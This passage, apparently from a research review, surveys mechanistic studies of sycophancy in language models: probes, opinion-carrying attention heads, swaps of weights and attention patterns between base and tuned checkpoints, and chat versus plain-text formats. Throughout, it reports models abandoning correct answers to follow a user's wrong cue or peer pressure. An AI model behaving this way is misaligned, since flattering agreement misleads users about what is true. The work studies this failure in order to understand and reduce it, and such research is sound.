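Pandey tested whether the error signal survived by training a probe to tell wrong user answers from right ones, then testing it on plain true and false statements. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one, so 0.5 is chance.

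| Model | Agreement before DPO | Agreement after DPO | Probe score before | Probe score after | Probe score in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Both changes in the probe score are within the 0.05 margin that Pandey set in advance. The result is more convincing for Mistral, because Gemma's probe started not far above chance and its score had less room to fall.

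This is good evidence that training can reduce agreement while the model still represents whether a claim is wrong. It provides little evidence about whether the model still has a path that carries the user's answer, because the probe doesn't test for one.

Pandey's training method narrows down what changed, because DPO adjusted only the query and value weights of the attention heads, through small low-rank additions, and left every block of neurons as it was. Changes within the heads were therefore enough to cut Mistral's agreement from 28% to 2%. These changes could have weakened heads that carry the user's answer, changed the inputs of later heads or strengthened a suppressor. Full post-training can also change the neurons, so it may work differently.

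### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Testing the masking claim requires tracking the heads that carry the user's answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* separates these from the heads that retrieve whatever answer the model gives. According to the paper, earlier work, including Pandey's, rarely made this distinction. The researchers used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option.

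Researchers ran a prompt with and without a stated opinion, then patched the last-token activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the patch began to restore the right answer around layer 12, but the model retrieves its answer only from layer 17 onwards. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model has a finished answer for later layers to override. As a control, the researchers swapped the labels of two options without stating an opinion. The early heads had little effect in this test, which suggests they carry the opinion rather than a choice of letter.

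Ablating a small set of these early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and left accuracy on ordinary questions almost unchanged. This is what one would expect from cue-following heads, and the opposite of what Pandey found for the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing a letter, so they do more than copy option labels.

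If post-training masked this path, the opinion heads would keep writing the user's answer and a later part of the model would cancel it. The comparison of base and tuned Llama-3.1-8B suggests otherwise, since the opinion heads became stronger and the model's agreement with users persisted. The same comparison in Llama-3.3-70B, where agreement nearly disappeared, would be more informative.

Suppression can also make a model give in. When the user asks "Are you sure?" without naming another answer, a different set of heads suppresses the model's original correct answer and promotes a new one. Researchers who find a strong suppressor in an assistant therefore have to check which answer it suppresses before concluding that it protects the model from a user's mistakes.

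## What happens when parts are exchanged between checkpoints?

Moving a part from one checkpoint into another is the most direct way to find out which part makes the difference. Most of the evidence of this kind comes from Gupta and colleagues, who found that in chat format, four of the six assistants they compared followed cues more often than their base models did. The three explanations therefore have to account for an increase in copying here, rather than the decrease in the worked example.

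### Giving a tuned model the base model's heads

Resetting eight of these heads undid most of the switches to the cued option in three models, but resetting the best eight in Qwen-2.5-14B undid only 44%. When Gupta and colleagues chose the heads using three types of cue and tested them on the fourth, resetting them still undid 60% to 98% of the switches in the two models they tried.

To test whether training had built cue-following into the weights of these heads, the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into each tuned model. Tulu-3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning, chose the cued option on 80% of the test prompts with its own weights and on 81% to 82% with the copied weights. For the Gemma-2-2B assistant, the rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. These ranges include runs that copied one whole attention layer. Copying the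 key and value weights, which Tulu's heads share in groups, made no real difference either. If supervised fine-tuning had built cue-following into these heads, Tulu's rate should have fallen towards the base model's 21%.

As a positive control, Gupta and colleagues put early layers from the fine-tuned Tulu model into the base model and left the base model's later layers alone. Replacing only the neuron blocks of the first two layers raised the rate from 21% to 57%. Replacing the first twelve layers raised it to 90%, above the fine-tuned model's 80%. All six cue-following heads identified in the related Llama assistant come after those twelve layers. The base model's own heads can therefore produce the full effect once they receive different inputs, as expected if fine-tuning changed earlier layers.

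The same transplant also raised the base model's accuracy from 3% to 72% when no cue was given. So the early layers may mainly have enabled the base model to answer multiple-choice questions in chat format, with cue-following as a consequence.

The weight copies could also miss a moderate change in the heads' weights, because they measure only which option wins. Suppose the copying head in the worked example became 30% weaker, falling from 10 to 7. B's logit would drop from 8 to 5.6, but C's is 5, so the model would still answer B. No run exchanged every attention weight in the relevant layers at once, and none put the base model's neuron blocks into the tuned model. Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training does not build this circuit, and allow that it may still change the heads.

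A second comparison gives weaker support. The researchers reset one attention layer at a time, at the last token, to its output without the cue. Resetting the most effective layer removed 51% of caving on average in five base models and 54% in the assistants made from them. The most effective layer was the same in three of the five pairs. This is only a rough check because some models were tested on as few as 12 questions.

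### The effect of the last training stage

Gupta and colleagues used two public pipelines to measure how a single training stage, reinforcement learning after DPO, changes cue-following. They compared the DPO checkpoint with the final checkpoint trained from it. They measured susceptibility, which is how much a cue naming a wrong option raises that option's probability, on questions that both checkpoints answered correctly without the cue. The table gives the change in susceptibility from the DPO checkpoint to the final one, in percentage points.

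| Model | Suggested answers in milder wordings | Four main cue types | Two other cue types | Arithmetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | +7.5 | +5.0 | +7.1 | +4.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | +7.4 | +5.3 | +3.6 | +11.6 |
| OLMo-2 13B | +1.5 | +0.9 | | |
| OLMo-2 32B | +3.1 | +3.6 | | |
| Tulu-3 70B | −0.1 | | | |

Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple testing. The models did not become reliably less confident on the uncued questions, so growing uncertainty probably doesn't explain the increase.

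The 70B result is nearly uninformative because the final stage changed that model's weights 45 times less than the 8B model's. The 8B model's weights changed by only about 0.07%, but this had a visible effect on its behaviour.

The increase varies by cue. In Tulu-3 8B, an earlier copy of the question with a wrong label gained 13.2 points, while a suggested answer in its standard wording gained 0.9, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 7.5 points in the table come from averaging over milder versions, such as a hedge or an admission of ignorance. Perhaps the standard wording already swayed the model about as far as it could. Counting tokens such as "(B" as answers, along with the bare letter, shrinks two of Tulu's four differences by a quarter to a third, though both stay significant.

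### Swapping attention patterns in six layers

Gupta and colleagues then swapped attention patterns to test whether this increase comes from a change in where heads attend. In both Tulu-3 8B and OLMo-2 7B, they chose the six layers directly below the lowest layer with a reader head, which are layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo.

On held-out questions with a suggested answer, swapping patterns between the DPO and final checkpoints transferred 72% to 73% of the difference in susceptibility in Tulu and 61% to 62% in OLMo. The swap worked about equally well in both directions, making the DPO checkpoint more susceptible and the final checkpoint less so. Answers to uncued questions stayed correct. For two other types of cue, the swap transferred 48% to 78% of the difference in the three cases with a measurable difference.

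For the control runs, Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set without middle or reader layers. Tulu failed this test because two random sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference. Both included layer 17, which holds Tulu's main writer head. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each pipeline, excluding the middle, reader and writer layers, and every set moved less than 30% of the difference in either direction. This is a convincing control for most of the network, but the researchers decided to treat layer 17 separately after seeing the first results, on the same questions.

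Layer 17 may be part of the explanation. Swapping its patterns alone moved 64% to 68% of Tulu's difference, and swapping them together with the six middle layers moved 88% to 89%. If the effects of layer 17 and the middle layers were independent, they would add up to well over 100%. The overlap suggests that the middle layers act largely through layer 17, by changing what the heads there attend to.

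Swapping the attention patterns in the three reader layers closed about half of the difference in susceptibility between OLMo's checkpoints, but in Tulu it moved susceptibility away from the other checkpoint's by more than a quarter of the difference. Rescaling the attention that Tulu's three reader heads give to the cue also did not move susceptibility towards the other checkpoint's. The changes that the last stage made in Tulu therefore do not seem to act mainly through the heads that attend to the cued letter.

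Gupta and colleagues list thirteen preset rules that their results did not meet, and the log in which they recorded the rules has no external timestamps. Several of these failures concern this experiment. The readers' attention to the cued letter was supposed to rise clearly between the two checkpoints on the four main cue types, but in Tulu it did not (t = 1.1, with a required value above 2). In the first run on the other cue types, one random set of layers in Tulu moved 47% of the difference, above the preset limit of 30%. The main effect still holds because it appears in both pipelines and in both directions, but the claim that it belongs to six particular layers is weaker.

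### Queries, keys and values

The shift in attention could come from the queries or the keys. The last stage could also have changed the values, which the pattern swap does not change. Gupta and colleagues swapped the queries, keys and values separately in the same six layers. The table shows the share of the difference that each swap moved in each direction.

| What the other checkpoint supplies | Tulu-3 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
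|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 72%, 73% | 61%, 62% |
| Queries only | 50%, 46% | 57%, 54% |
| Keys only | 45%, 35% | 22%, 24% |
| Values only | 38%, 33% | 21%, 28% |

In OLMo, exchanging only the queries shifted the effect nearly as much as exchanging the full attention patterns. In Tulu, the effect is spread more evenly across the parts. The researchers had expected the values to account for less than 30% of the effect, but in Tulu they accounted for more, so the last stage of training apparently changed what these heads write as well as where they attend. The parts' shares need not add up to the total effect.

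They also tried a much cruder intervention than swapping queries, adding one fixed vector per layer to the query at the last token of every prompt. Each vector was the average change in the query between the two checkpoints, measured on a separate set of questions. In Tulu, this moved 50% to 51% of the difference, as much as swapping the actual queries. Much of the change in Tulu could therefore be a constant shift that slightly alters what the heads attend to where the answer begins, whatever the question. In OLMo, the fixed vector moved only 23% to 24%, below the 30% threshold the researchers had set.

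### How far this supports an upstream change

The pattern swap is best explained by an upstream change, in which heads in the middle layers attend to different places, altering the residual stream so that the later heads that settle the answer receive a stronger signal from the cue. The swap leaves every weight of the receiving checkpoint in place, including those of its later neuron blocks. If the last stage had mainly weakened a suppressor in later layers, the DPO checkpoint would still have had its strong suppressor after the swap, and its susceptibility would hardly have risen, but it rose most of the way. Removal of the copying heads is not a plausible explanation either, because the effect of the cue grew.

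But "upstream" here means before the reader heads and layer 17. In the Llama assistant built from the same base model, Gupta and colleagues identified three writer heads, two of them in layer 15, which is one of the six layers swapped in Tulu. The swap may therefore have changed part of the circuit itself as well as its inputs.

The swap also doesn't show whether the middle heads' own weights changed or only their inputs. Copying the middle layers' query and key weights from one checkpoint to the other would help distinguish these possibilities, but Gupta and colleagues did not do this. They did copy weights between a base model and a tuned one, but for other heads. So for the last training stage, there is good evidence that attention in the middle of the network accounts for most of the change, but no evidence about which weights produce it.

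### Opinion heads in the base and tuned Llama

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares individual heads instead of layers. To test the early heads, its researchers patched each head's output at the last token from a run without a stated opinion into a run with one, and measured what share of the opinion's effect on the logits this undid. To test the late heads, they patched the output into a run with no stated opinion but with the labels of two options swapped, and measured what share of the swap's effect this undid. They ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B and on the assistant Meta made from it.

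| | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of tuned effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, tuned | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The late heads are practically unchanged. Most of the early heads already carry the opinion in the base model, but the ten strongest have more than twice the effect after tuning.

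Some of that doubling could be an artefact, because the researchers chose these ten heads for their strength in the tuned model, and heads picked this way tend to look weaker elsewhere. The other figures suggest that most of it is real. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the effects' spreads in the two models, which is about 2.0 for the early heads and 1.05 for the late ones. So the early heads as a whole, not just these ten, have larger effects after tuning.

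Both models received the opinion in the same words, "The answer is (B)", without "I believe", because that phrase implies a user talking to an assistant, a convention that a base model has not learned. But the tuned model received it inside its chat template and the base model received it as plain text, so part of the difference could come from the format. A head's patching effect also depends on the rest of the network. It may be larger because the head's weights changed, because its inputs changed, or because later layers respond more strongly to the same output.

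None of the ten opinion heads is an induction head. To count as one, a head had to score in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. Seven heads in the model did. The opinion heads' copying scores were close to those of a head that doesn't copy at all.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. In one, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as when the user gave just a letter. In the other, the researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. Heads that retrieve answers carried over the first question's answer. Opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect.

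These heads therefore seem to pass on a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which later heads then look up. This is copying only in a loose sense, so the stable induction scores in Bajaj and colleagues' four model families provide no evidence about these heads. Post-training could leave literal copying unchanged and still double the influence of a user's opinion.

The pattern swap by Gupta and colleagues covered layers 10 to 15 of Tulu-3 8B, which has the same architecture as the Llama assistant. In the Llama assistant, the opinion starts reaching the last token at about layer 12, and retrieval begins at layer 17. The opinion heads are therefore probably among the heads whose attention the last training stage shifted, though nobody has checked this head by head. If so, it would be more accurate to say that training strengthened the early part of the circuit than that it changed something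 outside it.

### Exchanging whole blocks of layers

A more general experiment tests how far a change in late layers depends on a change in early ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, cut each model in two at roughly 60% of its depth and combined the early layers of the base or tuned model with the late layers of either. This gives four combinations. Each run scores the next token at the first position where the two original models disagree. Let $Y(U, L)$ be the logit of the tuned model's choice minus that of the base model's choice, with early layers $U$ and late layers $L$. The quantity of interest is

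$$I = \big[Y(U_T, L_T) - Y(U_T, L_B)\big] - \big[Y(U_B, L_T) - Y(U_B, L_B)\big]$$

where $T$ stands for tuned and $B$ for base. The first bracket is what the tuned late layers add after tuned early layers, and the second is what they add after base early layers. In the worked example, where training lowers the copied token's logit by 7.2, different changes would give these results:

| What training changed | Late layers add, after base early layers | Late layers add, after tuned early layers | $I$ |
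|---|---|---|---|
| A late suppressor that always acts | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Only the early layers, including the copying head's inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A late suppressor that responds to a new signal from early layers | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Across five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added 2.44 logits when they followed tuned early layers and 0.76 when they followed base ones. The difference, $I$, was 1.68, and it was positive in every pair. The late layers therefore kept only about a third of their contribution when they ran on the base model's early layers. Post-training does change the late layers, but most of their effect depends on changes in earlier layers.

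This does not always happen. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the changes to the late layers work almost equally well with either model's early layers. On mathematical prompts, OpenMath2's late layers add 3.43 logits when they follow the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they follow OpenMath2's own.

$I$ seems to depend on what the model learns to respond to. Zhou trained two versions of a model to give the same answers in one of four formats, such as plain text or JSON. One version received the format request in ordinary language and the other as a made-up code such as "::DAX::". With the codes, $I$ was higher by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was higher in all six training runs. This is probably because early layers have to learn what a new code means before late layers can act on it. Chat role markers resemble these codes,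 so a change in copying that depends on them may well involve early layers.

Zhou did not examine copying, and the prompts cover conversation, formatting and safety. But the result suggests that a stronger suppressor found late in a tuned model might do little without that model's earlier layers. Researchers could check this by also testing the suppressor after the base model's early layers.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) report a similar but less detailed result for the features in a model's activations. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, on base models only. The same features described the chat versions' activations, but 7 to 9 percentage points less accurately. On tokens where the two models' activations clearly differed, only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same. Tuning apparently changes when features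 become active more than which features exist. This would alter the inputs of many heads without changing the heads themselves.

### Training a model to rely on its context

Developers sometimes want a model to copy more, for example when a document contradicts what the model remembers. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained one small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in nine ways and looked for changes in the heads that follow the context. They gave the model texts that contradicted facts it had answered correctly from memory. Among the answers that matched either the text or the model's memory, they measured the share that matched the text.

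The starting model followed the text 56% of the time. Five versions of GRPO raised this by at most 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning on conflicting texts raised it by 6 points and DPO by 9. On the dataset that supplied DPO's training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 59% to 96%.

They then switched off one head at a time in each trained model they examined to find the eight that mattered most. In every model, seven or eight of these were also among the starting model's top eight. The heads that mattered most for a control task requiring recall from memory included none of the eight. Switching off the context heads cut the score on conflicting texts by 6.8 logits and on the recall task by only 0.35, so these heads are fairly specialized.

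Before any training, Gupta and Gupta also estimated a direction in the residual stream that separates cases where the model follows the text from cases where it follows memory. Adding this direction to the starting model, at a strength that caused no serious side effects, reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. The DPO model followed the text 43% of the time when this direction was subtracted, compared with 70% when a random direction was subtracted.

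Subtracting the direction gives weaker evidence than adding it. A direction that promotes the text's answer should matter in any model that uses the text, fine-tuned or not, so subtracting it can remove more than training added. In the model fine-tuned on conflicting texts, subtraction lowered the rate to 27%, below the 46% for the starting model with a random direction added. Subtraction also produced more answers that followed neither source.

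So DPO can make a model copy much more from its context without recruiting a new set of heads. This doesn't establish whether DPO changed those heads' weights, because a head whose output doubled would still be among the top eight. Gupta and Gupta did not exchange weights or patterns between checkpoints. They also started from a finished assistant, so "pre-existing" means present before their own training, and the heads could have taken on this role during the original post-training.

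### How much of this is due to human feedback?

Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of human feedback. The clearest result for a single training stage, the increase in 12 of 13 tests, comes from the last stage of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, which uses verifiable rewards instead of human preferences. It isn't obvious why rewarding correct answers would make a model more likely to abandon one, and the increase may be a side effect of training on something else.

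The Tulu weight copy has the opposite problem, because its tuned model had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training. About 200 generic supervised examples without any cue were enough on their own to produce cue-following in chat format.

There is little evidence about the stage in between, which uses preferences. Gupta and colleagues tested it in Zephyr, a model whose training ends with DPO. Susceptibility rose by 5.4 points from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, a clear increase (t = 4.6). It rose by another 4.9 points from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, but with 100 questions this could be chance (t = 1.6). They also cite a study of OLMo-3 in which training suppressed persona directions mostly at the DPO stage, so preference training may sometimes reduce agreement.

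Zhou's measure rises along the Tulu-3 pipeline, from 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 at the end. Each figure uses the tokens where that checkpoint first disagrees with the base model, so the three figures describe different choices. Zhou warns against reading them as the effects of separate stages.

The comparison of base and tuned Llama doesn't separate the training stages, so the stronger opinion heads in Meta's assistant could come from supervised examples, preference training or the chat template in the prompt. Assistants built from the same base model can also differ more than successive training stages do. On matched questions, Meta's assistant was 15 to 16 points less susceptible to cues than the final Tulu-3 8B, about twice the 7.5 points that Tulu's last stage added with the milder wordings. That gap can't be attributed to human feedback either, because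 the two recipes differ in both data and methods.

A cleaner test would train two copies of one fine-tuned checkpoint on the same answer pairs, one with people's real choices and the other with those choices shuffled. Exchanging attention patterns and head weights between the two models would show what the preferences themselves had changed. Pandey used this kind of shuffled control for DPO but examined the result with probes.

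## Does copying return when the chat format is taken away?

Several of the comparisons so far ran the tuned model in chat format and the base model in plain text, or ran both models in only one format. The format alone can change what a model copies, so running both models in both formats (a two-by-two design) is safer.

Let $Y(w, f)$ be how often a model with weights $w$ copies in format $f$. Two differences matter most:

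$$\text{effect of training in plain text} = Y(\text{tuned}, \text{plain}) - Y(\text{base}, \text{plain})$$

$$\text{effect of the format on the tuned model} = Y(\text{tuned}, \text{chat}) - Y(\text{tuned}, \text{plain})$$

If RLHF suppresses copying only after an assistant marker, the first difference would be zero and the second would be negative. If it weakens copying everywhere, the first difference would be negative.

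### Six models in both formats

Gupta and colleagues tested six base models and the assistants made from them, each with and without the chat format. Within each format, they counted caving to the cue only on questions that the base model and its assistant both answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat format: base | Chat format: tuned | Questions (plain, chat) |
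|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% | 93, 37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% | 207, 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% | 173, 40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% | 254, 207 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% | 294, 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% | 142, 31 |

In chat format, tuning seems to greatly increase caving in both Gemma models, Llama and OLMo. In plain text, tuning clearly lowers caving in four of the six models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama, and makes no significant difference in Gemma-2-2B. Only OLMo's caving rises, from 33% to 43% (p = 0.04). When the researchers scored the text that the models wrote, instead of the scores for the option letters, OLMo's caving rose from 37% to 44%, which could be chance (p = 0.21).

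The chat-format columns are misleading for the four base models that can barely do the task in that format. They answer only 11% to 16% of the uncued questions correctly, so each comparison uses only 31 to 51 questions, and even those correct answers may be luck. For example, a base model might ignore the question after an assistant marker and always give C the highest score. It would be right whenever C is right, and no cue would ever change its answer, so its caving rate would be zero. Fine-tuning that taught this model to read the question would then appear to have taught it to cave. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat-format comparisons, including an earlier one of their own, seemed to show that alignment training creates the problem.

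The plain-text columns also have a weakness, because the letter scores matched the written answer on only 60% to 93% of prompts for most base models in plain text, compared with 94% to 100% for the tuned models that the researchers checked. In a smaller check, the figure for Gemma-2-2B was 56%, because that model often starts its answer with a new line. Still, every change from base to tuned kept its direction when the researchers scored the written answers instead, so the overall pattern is probably real.

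The table shows no sign that caving generally returns when tuned models lose their chat format, though the comparison is rough. Caving is higher in plain text than in chat format for Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B, about the same for Gemma-2-2B, and lower for the other three. These individual differences mean little because the two formats use different sets of questions. In four models, the tuned version caves less than its base model even in plain text, where there are no role markers.

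A suppressor that only role markers trigger can't explain that. Complete removal can't either, because these four assistants still follow the cue on 8% to 58% of the plain-text questions. That leaves a change that acts in both formats. The cue-following head could be weaker or redirected, or the components that oppose it could be stronger. Gupta and colleagues matched the questions on whether both models were correct, not on how confident they were, so the tuned models may also just favor the right answer by a wider margin.

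### Two hundred examples without a cue

If base models follow cues in plain text but hardly respond to them in chat format, something in post-training must make the behaviour carry over, and very little training is enough. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant exchanges from the Tulu-3 data, none of which contained a cue. They then tested the model in chat format on 400 cued prompts that had made Meta's own Llama assistant give in to the cue.

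In three runs with different random examples, the model chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of these prompts, compared with just over 20% for the base model and 80% for the Tulu-3 checkpoint trained on 939,000 supervised examples. After training on 200 examples of code, the model chose the cued option on 81% to 91%, so the content of the examples seems to matter little.

These rates count every cued prompt, including questions the model gets wrong without the cue. The briefly tuned models answered 48% to 54% of the uncued questions correctly, compared with 73% for the Tulu-3 checkpoint, and a model that can't answer a question may choose the cued option by default. The prompts were also chosen to be hard. The result was more reassuring on 383 prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers, where the cue raised the probability of the cued option by 47 percentage points after tuning on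 200 examples, the same as in the Tulu-3 checkpoint. In a repeat of the experiment, Gemma-2-2B also followed the cue strongly, though it answered only 29% of the uncued questions correctly on the prompts selected for caving.

The new caving depends partly on the same eight heads found in Meta's assistant. Resetting them undid 54% to 73% of the switches in the models tuned on generic examples and 37% to 58% in those tuned on code, while resetting random sets of eight undid at most 4%. But the fine-tuning adjusted attention and neuron weights in every layer, so it could have altered these heads directly.

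### Eight dialogue turns and no training

Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem without changing any weights. They placed eight turns of generic dialogue before the question and gave the whole prompt to the base model in chat format. On prompts that make an aligned model give in, the base model's rate of choosing the cued option rose from 22% to 69%.

Resetting three reader heads and three writer heads undid 53% of the switches that the dialogue had caused. Resetting only the writers undid 48%, and resetting only the readers undid 2%. Replacing the dialogue with three multiple-choice examples also turned on cue-following, and resetting the same six heads undid 60% of those switches. So the heads can follow a cue in chat format with exactly their pretrained weights.

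To test whether the chat roles matter, the researchers rewrote the eight exchanges as question-and-answer pairs inside a single user message. The table shows the results for the prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers.

| Model and prompt | Correct without the cue | Susceptibility | Caving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 31 points | 77% of 183 |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 6 points | 0% of 11 |
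| Base, chat format, after eight dialogue turns | 25% | 14 points | 46% of 97 |
| Base, chat format, after the same text without roles | 14% | 4 points | 0% of 53 |
| Tulu-3 after supervised fine-tuning, chat format | 56% | 47 points | 63% of 216 |

Dialogue with the roles included has part of the effect of fine-tuning, though still less than half of what the base model shows in plain text. Without the roles, the same words leave susceptibility about the same as with no dialogue.

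The difference in accuracy complicates this, because dialogue with roles makes the model better at answering and so gives it more correct answers to abandon. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked at the 41 prompts that the base model answered correctly after both versions. It abandoned its correct answer on 19 of them after the dialogue turns and on none after the text without roles. The 41 prompts repeat only 11 questions with different cues, so the effective sample is smaller. When the researchers counted by question, the difference was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but they had not planned this comparison in advance.

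Matching on correct answers may not fully solve the problem either. When the text has no roles, the model answers 14% of the prompts correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses that no cue would overturn.

Role markers alone may not be enough to make a model cave. In another version, a user stated a wrong fact in each of the eight turns and the assistant either agreed or corrected it. The caving rate was 0% to 1%, but the base model also answered only 3% to 5% of the uncued questions correctly, so the low rate could mean either that it didn't follow the cues or that it failed to answer the questions. The role effect was also much weaker in Gemma-2-2B, which caved on 7 of 42 matched prompts with roles and on none without. Its average susceptibility on those prompts was close to zero in both cases.

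### One added direction

The smallest change was a single vector. Gupta and colleagues calculated the average difference between the fine-tuned Tulu-3 checkpoint's residual stream and the base model's at layer 12, on the last token of uncued prompts. They then added that difference to the base model at the same place. On 120 prompts left out of the calculation, the modified base model chose the cued option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned checkpoint and 18% for the unmodified base model. A random vector of about the same size had no effect.

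Because layer 12 comes before all six of the Llama readers and writers, this is an upstream change in miniature.

Two caveats apply. The altered base model answered 40% of the uncued prompts correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned checkpoint, so part of its 87% may again come from questions it couldn't answer. Also, 45 of the 120 prompts repeated a question from the prompts used to calculate the vector, but with a different cue.

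The researchers also calculated a second vector from generic prompts that were not multiple-choice questions. It pointed in a fairly similar direction to the first, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7, but raised the rate only to 28%. A general shift towards behaving like an assistant therefore does not fully explain the first vector's effect.

Together, these experiments suggest that cue-following in chat format comes with the ability to answer multiple-choice questions there. Both a few such questions in the prompt and a vector calculated from them produce cue-following, while conditions that leave the model unable to answer do not. The earlier transplant of twelve early layers also raised both accuracy and caving. On this view, fine-tuning only has to get the model to treat a chat prompt as it already treats a plain-text quiz, where the base model follows cues readily, and doesn't have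 to teach it anything about cues.

Similar layers seem to be involved in plain text. Gupta and colleagues scaled the attention that layers 10 to 15 of the Llama base model give to the cue, from zero to four times its normal level, and susceptibility rose at every step, from 5 to 23 points. The attention patterns of these layers also account for most of the later change between Tulu-3's DPO and final checkpoints.

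### Peer pressure in four model families

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) is a second comparison of base and tuned models, with a stronger cue. Kumarappan and Mujoo gave models humanities questions with arguments from three other language models for a wrong answer, ending with a statement that all three agree. They kept only questions to which the tested model gave the right answer with a probability above 0.8 without pressure. The table shows their main measure, which they call yield, for three ways of presenting the arguments.

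| Family | Version | Named models, in a user turn | Unnamed views, in a user turn | Named models, in assistant turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 76% | 91% | 100% |
| | tuned | 76% | 81% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | base | 58% | 74% | 96% |
| | tuned | 87% | 57% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | base | 57% | 50% | 57% |
| | tuned | 15% | 25% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 5% | 8% | 92% |
| | tuned | 8% | 11% | 43% |

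The base and tuned rows for each family cover different sets of questions, because the base models passed the filter on 189 to 315 questions and the tuned models on 359 to 400. On the questions that both versions passed, the base model's yield was at least as high as the tuned model's in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Mistral. The 10 include ties and near-ties, so the count makes the pattern look more uniform than it is. Tuning made Gemma much more resistant and hardly changed Llama. It made Qwen more resistant only when the arguments came in assistant turns, where yield fell from 92% to 38% on the shared questions.

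Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pretraining causes the vulnerability and that RLHF partly mitigates it. The table supports the claim about pretraining well, but the claim about RLHF goes too far, because the tuned models had been through all of post-training, not just RLHF. In their main tables, yield is the share of questions on which the activations at layer 25 lie closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the right one, so it is not quite a count of wrong answers.

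The prompt format matters more for comparison with the caving results. Kumarappan and Mujoo put every prompt into a chat template and ended it with "The correct answer is (". They don't describe a separate format for the base models or a plain-text condition, so their results cover only the chat-format half of the two-by-two design.

The added ending probably explains why their base models could do the task in chat format at all. With it, the prompt ends in an opening bracket instead of a role marker, so the model only has to produce an option letter next. The Llama base model answered 203 of the 400 questions correctly and confidently with this ending. Gupta and colleagues tested the same model without such an ending and found that it could barely do the task.

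The ending may have moved the results towards the plain-text pattern. The two studies share three model pairs, and their chat-format results for Gemma-2-9B are opposite. Tuning seems to raise caving from 2% to 37% without the ending, but yield falls steeply when the ending is present, much as caving does in plain text. The studies also use different cues and questions, so the ending is only a plausible explanation. Adding it to the cued questions would be an easy test.

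The Qwen base model scores 92% in the assistant-turn column, against 5% when the same arguments appear in a user turn. This gap could reflect ordinary pattern completion more than trust in the speaker, because the assistant-turn prompt contains three arguments in a row that each state the same answer, and a base model that continues patterns would add a fourth. If pattern completion does explain the result, this condition is closer to what induction heads do than a single suggested answer is, though nobody has checked which heads are responsible.

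Kumarappan and Mujoo located the effect in the tuned Llama by patching in activations from a run without pressure. Patching at any layer from 18 onwards recovered almost all of the probability that the right answer had lost. Nearly all of the damage arose in layers 14 to 18, through attention rather than the neuron blocks. For the base models, they report only where the wrong answer first overtakes the right one. In Llama, this is layer 17 or 18 in the base model and layer 17 in the tuned one, which suggests a shared mechanism but does not prove it.

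### A behaviour that does return

Self-description is an example of a behaviour that does come back in plain text. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) gave eight pairs of base and tuned models ten prompts about themselves and collected ten answers to each. Another language model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" or a claim of experience such as "I feel".

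| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Answers with a claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

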